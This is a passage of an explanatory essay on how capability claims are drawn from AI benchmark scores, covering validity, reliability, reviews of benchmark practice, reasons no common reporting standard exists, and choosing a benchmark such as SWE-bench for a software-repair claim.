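# How to make and judge capability claims from AI benchmarks, and why there is no common standard

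## What a benchmark score is and what a capability claim adds to it

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to measure and compare AI models. The result is usually a percentage. Many benchmarks test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, which take in text and write text in reply. Most people care about the score because they want to know whether the model can do something useful, such as write working software, answer a patient's question or help with a chemistry project. A capability claim is a statement of this kind, about what a model can do beyond the score it obtained. There are no agreed rules for supporting or wording such claims. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote in a January 2026 notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*,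 that consistent practices for evaluating AI "are only beginning to emerge".

### How a benchmark produces a score

GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics, is a good illustration of the mechanics because its items are simple. Researchers at OpenAI released it in 2021. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) describes 8,500 word problems written by people, with about 1,000 set aside for testing. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve them all. In one problem, which *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reproduces, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the model has to find the total, 72.

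To test a model on this item, an evaluator puts the item in a prompt, the text that the model receives. The prompt may contain only the problem, or it may add instructions and a few solved examples. The evaluator also sets how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words (the temperature), how much text it may write and, for many recent models, how much reasoning it does before it answers. A short program then extracts the final number from the model's reply and compares it with the answer key. Under the rule known as exact match, 72 earns one point and anything else earns none. The score is the average over all items, so a model that solves 900 of 1,000 problems scores 90%.

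Exact match checks only the final number. Cobbe and colleagues noted that some solutions reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, and these still get full credit. Benchmarks with open-ended answers need more elaborate scoring, usually a marking scheme that a human or an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's answers) applies to each reply.

Items, prompts, settings, tools, number of attempts and scoring make up the evaluation protocol, and changing any of them can change the score. In the GSM8K paper, Cobbe and colleagues trained a model with 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, to write out its working before the answer, and it solved 20.6% of the problems. When they trained the same base model to give the answer alone, it solved 5.2%. They also had a model write 100 solutions to each problem and used a second model, trained to recognise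 correct solutions, to pick the best one. This raised scores about as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size. Their models could also call on a calculator, whereas the models in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* did their own arithmetic. Two scores reported as "GSM8K accuracy" may therefore come from quite different tests.

Even the person running a test may not know every part of its set-up. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of nine countries and the European Union), lists several ways a provider may serve a degraded version of a model. For example, the provider may have stored the model's parameters at lower precision to save memory, or its software may have a bug. Testers can seldom detect either problem from the overall score alone.

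A score therefore describes a model together with its test set-up. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) includes the means of access, settings, tools and computing budget in its description of the system under test, alongside the system's name and version. "Model A scores 90%" leaves out the set-up, which can matter as much as which model was tested.

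### From phenomenon to claim

A benchmark uses something a program can count to measure an ability that nobody can observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, describes a chain from phenomenon to task to metric to claim. The phenomenon is the ability of interest, which psychologists call a construct when it can't be observed. A task stands in for the phenomenon, a metric scores the task, and the score is the basis for a claim about the phenomenon. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is exact match. The claim might be that a model is good at mathematical reasoning.

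Each step from a GSM8K score to a claim about mathematical reasoning is imperfect. The problems require nothing beyond early algebra, so they leave out most of mathematics. They also require skills other than mathematical reasoning: a model can fail by misreading the story or by making an arithmetic mistake. Cobbe and colleagues supplied the calculator to reduce the arithmetic mistakes. Exact-match scoring then ignores the working, which would show the reasoning. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school maths questions, but they ask for greater clarity where readers stretch "math problems" into "logical reasoning". They also point to a study in which models did markedly worse on a new set of similar questions. The likely cause is contamination, the presence of benchmark items or answers in a model's training data, and to that extent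 the original scores measured memorization.

High scores are also hard to interpret when the benchmark itself contains errors. By early 2025, leading models solved about 95% of GSM8K, and some developers had stopped reporting it because they thought the remaining errors were faults in the benchmark. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked this by taking a sample of problems and inspecting every one that at least one of several models got wrong. The share of mislabelled or badly written problems was larger than the share that leading models were reported to miss, so a gap of a point or two near the top is weak evidence of a difference between models. But after the researchers cleaned GSM8K and fourteen other old benchmarks, leading models still made real mistakes on elementary word problems, so the missing 5% was not all noise.

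### Validity, reliability and uncertainty

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports an interpretation of a score. It is usually called construct validity when the interpretation names a construct. Validity is a property of the interpretation, so the same score can be good evidence for a narrow claim and poor evidence for a broad one. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote in 1955 that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences" (quoted in *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025).

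Reliability is how consistent the results are when an evaluator tests the same model again under the same conditions. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a second run can produce a different score. (Vendrow and colleagues use the word in another sense, for near-perfect accuracy on a kind of task.)

Benchmark scores carry statistical uncertainty because the items are only a sample of the possible questions. According to the trade news site ExecutiveGov, NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact items, from generalized accuracy, which is the expected performance on the wider set of questions that the items represent. The standard error is the typical amount by which an estimate varies from sample to sample, so it indicates how far a score may be from generalized accuracy.

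A test can be reliable without being valid. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, gives the invented example of a coding benchmark that produces almost the same ranking of models on every run. Its developers copied the items from a popular programming-tutorial site, and the top models are exactly those whose training data included that site. The benchmark therefore consistently measures which models have memorised the solutions. Adding another thousand items from the same site would reduce the standard error but wouldn't fix this problem.

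### Four claims from one result

GPQA is a benchmark of 448 multiple-choice questions by experts in biology, physics and chemistry. The Stanford researcher Anka Reuel used it as her main example in a talk on misread scores: Reuel (2025), in *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, pointed out that Anthropic had presented a result of 87% on it as evidence of "graduate level reasoning". Suppose, to take an invented result, that model A answers 394 of the 448 questions correctly, or 88%. People might then say any of the following:

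1. Model A answered 88% of these items correctly under these settings.
2. Model A is better than model B.
3. Model A has graduate-level scientific ability.
4. Model A can do a scientist's work.

To support the statement about these items under these settings, the evaluator only has to describe the protocol honestly, check that the scoring program read the answers properly, and make sure that the model did not look up the answers online during the test. The statement would be true even if the model had memorised all 448 answers in training, so it is a weak claim. The claim that the model would do about as well on similar questions needs more support. The items must fairly represent the wider set of similar questions, contamination would invalidate the claim, and the evaluator must account for sampling error. If the 448 questions were a random draw from that wider set, the standard error would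 be about 1.5 percentage points.

Now suppose model B scores 86%, or 385 correct answers. A leads by only nine questions, and a different sample of questions might reverse the order, so the comparison needs an estimate of the uncertainty in the difference. The test must also be fair. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators always to grade models by the same criteria, but gives them more flexibility in prompting. Identical prompts suit a study of how models respond to one fixed procedure, but evaluators studying what each model can do may have to adapt the prompt to the model, since a prompt that works badly with B is weak evidence of what B could do. If A had 100 attempts at each question and B had one, the extra attempts might explain the whole gap. Even if A clearly wins a fair comparison, the result is evidence only that A is better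 at questions of this type.

"Graduate-level scientific ability" is a construct in the sense used by Salaudeen and colleagues, meaning that it takes an argument to connect it with any measurement. They distinguish constructs from criteria, which an evaluator can measure directly, such as accuracy on multiple-choice science questions. To connect GPQA scores with scientific ability, an evaluator has to show that the benchmark covers enough of what that ability involves, that its scores agree with other tests of the ability, and that a model cannot do well by recall alone. Salaudeen and colleagues looked for this support in the original GPQA paper. They credited the benchmark for its expert-written questions and for the wide gap between expert and non-expert performance, but found no comparison with other tests of reasoning and no evidence that settled whether the scores reflect reasoning or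 specialised knowledge. They reviewed only that paper, so later studies could fill some of the gaps. Reuel's objection is harder for later studies to address because it concerns the benchmark's content, which covers three sciences, all in multiple-choice form. "Graduate-level" also implies a comparison with people, which requires results from graduate students who answered the same questions under comparable conditions.

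A benchmark score can still be evidence of a broader ability. Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge that when a new training method improves results on several benchmarks, it tends to improve results on new tasks too. But the score alone cannot show how far that ability extends beyond the benchmark.

The claim about a scientist's work concerns results in a workplace, so evidence for it has to come from a similar setting. Scientists form hypotheses, design experiments and interpret data that may be wrong or incomplete, without a short list of options that includes the right answer. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter makes the same point with medicine, where a model might score 95% on textbook questions and still be of little use in a clinic, where the questions are noisier and more ambiguous. Suitable evidence would include whole research tasks, done with the tools and time that a scientist would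 have. Specialists would judge the results against what human scientists produce. The evidence would also include the number of failures and how many of them a supervisor would catch.

Salaudeen and colleagues argue that a score that reliably predicts an outcome can support a claim about that outcome, even if people disagree about what ability the test measures. To use GPQA this way, someone would have to collect scores from many models, assess the research each one produced, and show that higher-scoring models produce better research. Model A may well be able to do a scientist's work, but a multiple-choice score is weak evidence that it can.

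### Who acts on the claims

NIST counts procurement specialists and business decision-makers among the users of evaluation reports, and a company choosing a model wants to know whether it can take over a specific task. Regulators also have a use for benchmarks. Salaudeen and colleagues note that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to them as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk, and developers of models in the higher class have heavier obligations. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief by four of the same researchers, asserts that high-stakes decisions on regulation, funding and deployment already rest on questionable readings of benchmark results. It advises policymakers to ask what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match.

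Developers also use capability evaluations to decide whether a model is safe to release. For a buyer, the more harmful error is overestimating the model, but for a release decision it is often underestimating it. That decision may depend on the claim that a model cannot do something, such as help with a cyberattack. A low score supports that claim only if the evaluators tried hard to bring out the ability. This effort, called elicitation, involves adjusting prompts, tools and settings until the model shows what it can do. The International Network warns that without it, an evaluation can miss capabilities that a model does not display under its default settings.

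## How claims are made today and why no common standard has formed

Researchers usually introduce a benchmark in a conference paper, and companies later quote scores on it when they release a model. Several groups have reviewed these papers and announcements to see how people support their claims.

### What benchmark papers report

Bean and colleagues, whose steps from phenomenon to claim appeared above, did the largest review of the papers. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and narrowed these to 2,189 with a keyword search. A language model then screened out off-topic papers, and 29 experts read the remaining 522 and kept 445. Each paper had one expert reviewer, who answered a fixed list of questions about the phenomenon, the source of the items, the scoring and the evidence for its conclusions.

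Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined the phenomenon they set out to measure. The reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, because the concept has many possible definitions or no clear one. About 41% of the papers therefore had a widely accepted definition. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The usual formula for the standard error assumes random sampling, but only 17.1% of the papers drew any of their items at random from a defined set.

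Just over half of the papers (53.4%) gave some evidence of construct validity, but the standard was low. Authors could meet it just by suggesting that their design captured what users want better than earlier ones did. Fewer papers made comparisons that help readers interpret a score, such as with similar benchmarks (35.2%) or human performance (32.4%).

The papers stop at 2024 and come from academic conferences, so they show how people design benchmarks more than how companies use them. Coding the papers also took a good deal of judgement. When a second expert reviewed 46 of them, mean agreement was 0.524 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). On a yes-or-no question, the two experts would then give the same answer for about three papers in four. Differences of a few percentage points therefore mean little, especially on whether a definition is contested. The 16.0% figure is probably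 more reliable, since checking whether a paper contains an error bar takes less judgement.

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) looked at fewer benchmarks in more detail, scoring 24 against 46 criteria drawn from the literature and from interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers and researchers. The developers of 14 benchmarks had neither tested the same model more than once nor reported any uncertainty, and the developers of 17 had provided no easy way to reproduce the published results. MMLU, a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions that was then among the most quoted benchmarks in the field, scored lowest, with an average of 5.5 out of 15. GPQA averaged 11.0. The companies behind GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini had reported scores on both without mentioning the difference in quality.

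*BetterBench* is now mostly of historical interest because developers have moved on from the tests it scored. It also left out construct validity, which its authors thought only specialists in each field could judge, so a high mark means good documentation and usable code. GPQA scored well, but Salaudeen and colleagues found gaps in the evidence that it measures scientific reasoning.

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) sorts about 110 critical studies into nine groups of problems, including poor documentation, weak construct validity, commercial pressure and gaming. The researchers worked at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre but wrote in their own name. They began with one well-known critique and followed citations outwards from it. Because they were looking for criticism, their review covers the complaints well but cannot show how common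 each problem is. Many of the complaints are older than chatbots. By 2021, Liao, Taori and colleagues had reviewed 107 survey papers, on subjects from computer vision to recommender systems, and found much the same failures in all of them.

### What companies announce

Most people encounter benchmark scores in announcements of new models. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded by hand every benchmark that 11 major developers (seven American or European, four Chinese) named when they announced 139 models during 2025. For each of the 231 benchmarks, the researchers looked up what its creators say it measures and assigned it to one or more of 22 categories of ability. They could then compare the creators' description with the company's label for the result.

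The developers' choices overlapped little. Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in the announcements of only one developer, and 89 appeared in only one release. These counts somewhat overstate the disorder, because a test that one company mentioned once counts as much as a widely used one. The sample could also include models that generate images, audio or video, which need their own tests. But even the most popular benchmark, AIME 2025, a set of problems from a US school mathematics competition, appeared in only 46.8% of the announcements, and the tenth most popular appeared in 24.5%. Someone who wants to compare two new models on a particular test will often find that one of the announcements omits it.

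Companies also disagreed about what the tests measure. LiveCodeBench describes its set of programming problems as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that cited it presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" in one release to "Cost-efficient Intelligence" in another. GPQA presents its questions as a way to study how people can supervise an AI system whose answers they cannot easily check, but companies quote its hardest subset, GPQA Diamond, as a measure of ability.

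Criticism did not stop companies from quoting Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the test's text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of that year's mentions of the benchmark came after the report, though companies might have quoted it even more without the criticism.

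Baack and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks in these announcements work mainly as "flexible narrative devices" for telling a story of progress. Their counts are good evidence that companies choose and label tests inconsistently, but the motive is their interpretation. A company might also switch tests because an old one has become too easy or a new one is closer to what its customers do. The study covers a single year, and one author assigned the categories, though the others reviewed them. It examines how companies advertise their results and leaves out technical reports and model cards, where developers describe a model's testing and safety in more detail and may provide better evidence.

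### Company announcements and commercial reward

People have offered at least seven explanations for the lack of a common standard. Nobody has tested them by experiment, but we can check whether the same faults appear where a supposed cause is absent.

Peer review did not enforce a common standard for capability claims. Leading conferences had accepted all 445 papers in the review by Bean and colleagues, and 84% of those papers used no uncertainty estimate or statistical test. The move of claims from peer-reviewed papers to company announcements, where no referee can ask for a missing error bar, is therefore at most a partial explanation for the lack of a standard. Baack and colleagues assume this move has happened, although data from one year cannot show a change over time. There is firmer evidence that industry has come to build most of the largest AI models. Eriksson and colleagues cite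 a study in which its share rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. The move to announcements probably did more harm to the selection of results, since a company can run dozens of tests and show only the ones that suit it.

High scores also bring customers, investors and publicity, and companies respond to these rewards. In the 2025 announcements, companies reported their own models' scores on 36 benchmarks that they had wholly or partly created. OpenAI alone highlighted ten of its own. Branford and Kraft (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Trap* that benchmarks stay influential more because of such rewards than because they measure well. They say this doesn't require bad faith, because each lab has a defensible reason to report the scores that everyone else reports, and that the resulting contest favours the richest labs. Their argument is plausible, but they support it with political philosophy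 and a few disputed company scores and don't measure the effect.

Reuel and colleagues more charitably assume that people who build poor benchmarks do not know what a good one requires. This partly fits the academic record, because university researchers with nothing to sell leave out the same things that companies do. But academics also have career incentives. Eriksson and colleagues quote research arguing that when a paper has to beat the best existing score to be publishable, careful evaluation takes time away from work that advances a career. There is good evidence that these commercial and academic incentives exist, but how much of the poor practice they cause is a matter of inference.

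### Speed, cost and confidentiality

Models change faster than anyone can validate the tests. Of the benchmarks that companies highlighted in 2025, 71.9% were at most three years old. The four most popular were AIME 2025, GPQA Diamond, LiveCodeBench and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. By October 2026, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, listed all four as "Legacy Evaluations". A test is usually retired when it is saturated, meaning that leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. Koyejo's 2026 essay *Compass and certificate* cites a finding that close to half of widely used benchmarks are saturated. A major conference typically takes five or six months to publish a paper, and a study of whether scores predict anything outside the test would take longer. *AI Measurement Science*, the Stanford AIMS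 Lab textbook whose chapter on validity was cited earlier, states that new benchmarks appear faster than researchers can characterise them as measuring instruments.

In Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, two of the research group's staff discuss why saturation is less worrying than it seems and how AI can speed up the building of new tests. That would help supply test items but would not do much for validation, which means collecting evidence from outside the test. The AI researcher Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, writes that the field has a much clearer idea of how to raise scores than of how to create meaningful benchmarks at the frontier.

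Speed cannot be the whole explanation, though, because some benchmarks lasted long enough for a thorough study. MMLU dates from 2020 and was still among the ten most popular benchmarks in 2025. In that time researchers found that its answer key was wrong for many questions, but companies kept quoting its scores. Calculating a standard error takes only minutes, so there is time to do it even for a short-lived benchmark.

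There is less direct evidence about cost. Good evidence can be expensive, for example when experts have to answer the same questions as the model or when a long task has to run many times. Eriksson and colleagues cite one estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Few outsiders could afford to repeat such a test. But for a simple test like GPQA, a basic standard error requires only the score and the number of items, and writing down the settings takes almost no effort. Reuel and colleagues also noted that benchmark developers could meet many of their criteria with little effort, for example by naming a contact person. Cost may explain why so few papers include a human baseline, but it is a poor explanation for the missing error bars.

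Confidentiality is a good explanation for why so little is known about how far training data overlap with test items. Eriksson and colleagues cite a 2024 study of 30 models in which the developers of only nine reported this overlap, and outsiders usually cannot check it because the training data are secret. Confidentiality explains other gaps less well. Most of the benchmarks in *BetterBench* lacked an easy way to reproduce the results, even though the benchmarks were public. Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, did not agree on tests either. Of the benchmarks they highlighted, 66.5% appeared in three releases or fewer, compared with 51.3% for closed models. Some secrecy also helps keep measurements valid, because unpublished test items are less likely to end up in training data.

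### Disagreement over words

People who use the same word for an ability often mean different things by it. Reasoning, for example, has no agreed definition, though it was the most common subject in the review by Bean and colleagues, at 18.5% of the benchmarks. Baack and colleagues examined five popular benchmarks of general knowledge, at least one of which appeared in 74.5% of the announcements. All five benchmark papers distinguish knowledge from reasoning, but none defines the difference. GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam were designed to have questions whose answers nobody could simply look up, so that a model would have to reason. But an obscure fact is also hard to look up, and a model that had memorised it could answer without reasoning.

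Claims of general ability cause the most trouble. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Raji, Bender and colleagues argued that no dataset can stand for a general ability such as "language understanding". The title comes from a Sesame Street picture book about a museum that claims to hold everything in the world but has a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. A benchmark is also a finite collection, and somebody chose its contents for a particular purpose at a particular time. Raji and colleagues thought benchmarks were useful for comparing methods on a defined task, but they objected to treating the best score on a limited collection as a milestone on the way to general ability.

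The objection still applies to Humanity's Last Exam. Mathematics makes up 41% of its questions, and the humanities and social sciences together make up 9%. The paper says that a high score would not by itself indicate artificial general intelligence, but it also describes the exam as the final academic benchmark of its kind, so a reader could easily infer a larger claim than the questions support.

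The well-documented disagreement over how to define reasoning explains why there is no accepted test of it, but does less to explain why there are no rules for reporting. A rule could require everyone to state their definition without requiring them to agree on one, and people who define reasoning differently can still report how many attempts the model had.

### Nobody has authority over the claims

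Other industries have strict rules as well as large commercial rewards. Eriksson and colleagues give the examples of cars, aeroplanes, medical devices and drugs, which have to comply with safety regulations. No regulator decides what a company must show before it says that a model has graduate-level reasoning. NIST has begun to write guidance, but companies are free to ignore it. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a research group's description of its work at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, says that machine learning has largely followed an "anything goes" principle, with competition on benchmarks as the only check.

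With no authority to choose them, benchmarks become standard by accident. Eriksson and colleagues describe how researchers often introduce a new benchmark in the same paper as a new model. If the model becomes popular, others cite the benchmark too, and soon reviewers expect it. The benchmark's creators may have chosen the items for convenience and never meant it to become a standard.

The field's history seems to support this explanation. Raji and colleagues trace today's benchmarks to the Common Task Framework, which researchers in speech recognition and machine translation adopted in the 1980s with money from DARPA, the US military's research agency. The framework consisted of a public set of training data, a group of registered competitors, and a referee who scored their entries. Today, a company announcing a language model often picks the tests, runs them and reports the results itself.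 The field had a common procedure when a funder could set the terms, but it lost the referee as benchmarks spread.

This is only one case, and an easy one, since a referee can compare a speech transcript with what the speaker actually said. Authority may also not be enough on its own. Conferences can reject papers but have not used that power to require uncertainty estimates. Still, the lack of an authority fits the overall pattern better than the other explanations do, because it would leave undone the steps that take little effort as well as those that take a lot. This is an inference, and no study has compared otherwise similar fields with and without such an authority.

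### Why benchmarks worked without a theory

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute, accepts nearly all of the criticism but still thinks benchmarks have served the field well. In an October 2026 interview with Quanta Magazine, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art*, he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". He makes the full case in his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) and summarises it in an essay of the same title for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems.

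The basic method in machine learning is to split data into a training set and a test set, let anyone use the training set however they like, and rank the resulting models on the test set. According to statistical theory, the test set should stay hidden, because developers who keep checking their scores on it will gradually fit their models to its quirks. But machine-learning researchers put their test sets on the internet, and more than 15,000 papers report results on one small collection of images, CIFAR-10. In theory, this much reuse should have made the results worthless.

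Researchers later checked whether they had. Popular models ranked in largely the same order on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet, a much larger image benchmark that was central to the rise of deep learning in the 2010s. One team then used noisy web data to build ImageNot, a dataset as different from ImageNet as possible in everything but size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

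Koyejo describes a 2019 study in which researchers made a new test set for ImageNet and found that accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, while the order of the models stayed almost the same. If the new pictures are somewhat harder, every model loses points, but the better ones can still rank higher. The original score, however, no longer shows how often a model will be right on new pictures. Hardt concludes that rankings, not scores, are the main scientific product of benchmarks.

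This is a real objection to the idea that a field needs a theory of measurement before it can make progress. But the argument is made from hindsight, as Hardt acknowledges, and rests mostly on image classification. Hardt's essay gives three reasons why it is weaker for language models.

Language models train on huge collections of text from the web, and outsiders don't know how much of it resembles the test. A worse model may rank higher because it trained on more text like the test. Hardt proposes giving every model the same additional training on the task before testing it, but outsiders may not be able to do that with a closed model.

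Many benchmarks for language models also combine several tasks into one ranking, and the order of the leading models can change even when the models themselves do not. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks, B beats A on a third, and the overall ranking adds up each model's places, with the lowest total winning. A has 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 and B has 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, so A wins. Now add two weaker models that finish behind both on the first two tasks but between B and A on the third. A drops to fourth place on that task and has 1 + 1 + 4 = 6, while B still has 5 and now wins.

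People are also running out of ways to check model answers that are better than what they could write themselves. LLMs can act as judges instead, but they tend to favour their own output. Statistical methods can correct some of this bias using a few human judgements. But when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human judgements would.

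Koyejo offers a way to reconcile Hardt with the critics. Developers can use a benchmark as a compass, to see whether a change improved their model. Buyers and regulators want a certificate, a score that itself indicates the model is good enough. Interviews with practitioners support this distinction. All of them used benchmarks to compare models, but those working on products and policy often found the same benchmarks inadequate for real decisions. A developer who misreads a benchmark loses some training time, whereas a bad certificate can harm users who had no say in the decision.

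Among the four claims about GPQA, Hardt's evidence helps support "Model A is better than model B", provided that the two models had similar preparation for the test. It doesn't support "graduate-level scientific ability", which depends on the level of the score, so a single standard for "valid benchmarks" would fail to distinguish the two claims. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, work out what validity requires in three cases: engineering progress on ImageNet, weather forecasts for policymakers, and predictions of how people's lives turn out.

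### Whether a standard would come too early

Another argument against a common standard is that it would lock in methods that are still poor. Existing unofficial standards provide some evidence for this. MMLU stayed popular for years after critics found errors in it. Branford and Kraft describe a similar case in RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark for hateful and toxic language that relies on an automatic scoring service called Perspective. It became the accepted measure despite known biases, and Perspective is about to close.

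A dominant test can also shape research. Eriksson and colleagues cite work arguing that several alternatives to deep learning declined after about 2014 partly because the field emphasized accuracy scores, which rise reliably with scale in deep learning. An official standard written in 2021 might well have required multiple-choice tests like MMLU, which reveal little about models that now carry out long tasks with tools.

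The worry is reasonable for a standard that would lock in particular tests, but much less so for rules on disclosure. A rule that everyone must report the settings, the number of attempts and the uncertainty would have worked for GSM8K in 2021 and would work for a new benchmark today. Eriksson and colleagues take a position close to this one. They don't think standard metrics are necessarily needed, but they want a standard way to judge whether a benchmark deserves trust.

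Reuel and colleagues admit that developers could game a checklist like theirs by meeting only the easiest criteria, but argue that the resulting benchmark would still be better than one that met none. That is probably true, but a buyer might take a high checklist score as a sign of validity, which the checklist does not assess.

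## Defining the capability and choosing a benchmark that measures it

Disclosing every setting does not help if the benchmark measures the wrong thing. Before running a model, the person making a capability claim should therefore write the claim down, define the ability it names, separate that ability into parts, and only then look for a benchmark. People may be tempted to start with a well-known benchmark instead and take the claim from the benchmark's name.

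### Writing the claim and defining the construct

Suppose a software company wants to know whether model A could handle its bug reports. "Model A can repair software" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify which software, how much help the model gets, or who decides whether a repair is good. A testable version would be that model A, given a bug report and the code, can write a fix that the maintainers (the people who decide which changes go into the software) accept for at least half of the reports.

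The construct is the ability to change existing code so that a reported fault goes away and everything else keeps working. The company should say that this excludes adding features, designing new programs and finding unreported faults. Bean and colleagues add that when people disagree about what a concept is, it helps to state what it is not, for example that repeating memorised answers is not reasoning. Similarly, recalling a previously published fix is not repairing software.

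The ability also has several parts. The model has to understand the report, find the fault, write the change, avoid breaking other code and follow the project's conventions. Measuring these separately is useful because some failures matter more than others. If a company's reviewers have time, they can tidy up a correct but ugly fix, but a neat change in the wrong place is worthless. A single pass rate either counts both as failures or doesn't measure the ugliness at all.

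### The eight recommendations as a checklist

Bean and colleagues ended their review with eight recommendations for people who build benchmarks. Someone choosing a benchmark can turn each recommendation into a question about it.

| Recommendation | Question for the claim about software repair |
|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | Do the creators explain what they count as a repair and what they leave out? |
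| Measure only the phenomenon | Can a model fail for reasons unrelated to repair, such as the format of its reply? |
| Construct a representative dataset | Do the items resemble the reports that the company receives? |
| Acknowledge the limitations of reusing datasets | If the items come from an older source, which of its faults came with them? |
| Prepare for contamination | Could the model have seen these bugs and their fixes in training? |
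| Use statistical methods to compare models | Do the published scores come with an estimate of uncertainty? |
| Conduct an error analysis | Has anyone read the failed attempts to find out why they failed? |
| Justify construct validity | What evidence connects the score with fixes that maintainers accept? |

Measuring only the intended capability is hard because almost every item also tests whether the model can follow instructions. If a benchmark requires answers in JSON, a strict notation for structured data, a model can solve the problem and still score zero for a missing bracket. Bean and colleagues suggest testing formatting separately, or allowing retries, to see how much of the score depends on formatting.

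Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran into this problem when they compared their own results on 14 benchmarks with those from *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*. On four benchmarks that ask for free text and score it by exact match, the two sets of rankings hardly agreed. Their average correlation was 0.25, where 1 means an identical order, compared with 0.74 on the other ten benchmarks. The likely cause of the low agreement was that the earlier evaluators had shown the models solved examples, which also demonstrate the answer format, and Desai's team had not. These figures are rough because only three models appeared in both sets.

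A dataset can also cover the right subject and still be unrepresentative of it. Students take the AIME mathematics competition without a calculator, so the examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues point out that a score on these problems would not predict performance on the same kinds of problem with larger numbers, where language models struggle.

A benchmark that reuses exam questions also keeps other design choices that suit human pupils. For example, an exam rarely asks the same question in several wordings, but small changes in wording can change a model's answer, so a benchmark for models should vary the wording of its questions.

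Error analysis can change how we interpret a low score. Bean and colleagues describe a study in which researchers repeated their trials and found that the highest scores came from replies the models seldom produced, so the models could do the tasks but were unlikely to. A company that wants reliable repairs would treat this as a failure, but someone assessing whether a model could ever do something dangerous would not.

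### Content validity: do the items cover the claim?

Content validity is how fully a benchmark's items cover the ability in the claim. To check it, the company lists the components of that ability and the conditions of its own work, reads a sample of items, and marks which components and conditions each item covers.

SWE-bench, released in 2023, is the obvious candidate for software repair. Its items come from resolved issues, mostly bug reports, in 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. For each item, the model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. A program then runs tests that the model cannot see. Some failed before the original fix and should now pass, while others passed before and should still pass. The model solves the item only if every test passes.

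Some of these items turned out to be unfair, so OpenAI had developers check them and published a subset of 500 in August 2024. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents the subset as a more reliable test of the ability to "solve real-world software issues". This phrase covers far more than the items do. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) call it one of the best public tests of coding agents, but say it is limited by its focus on simple bug fixes in familiar open-source projects. In a sample of 95 issues from the subset, the human fix changed about 17 lines of code on average.

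The items cover the parts of the company's claim about finding a fault, writing a change and not breaking other code. They don't cover following the project's conventions, because the tests only check how the code behaves. If the company's own code is private and written in Java, the benchmark includes neither private code nor Java. The company can then narrow its claim to small repairs in well-known Python projects, or look for items based on code like its own.

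### Predictive validity: does the score match the outcome?

Checking predictive validity means comparing the scores with the outcome that the claim is about. For software repair, the best evidence is *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project. Four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five models. Nearly all the patches had passed the automated tests.

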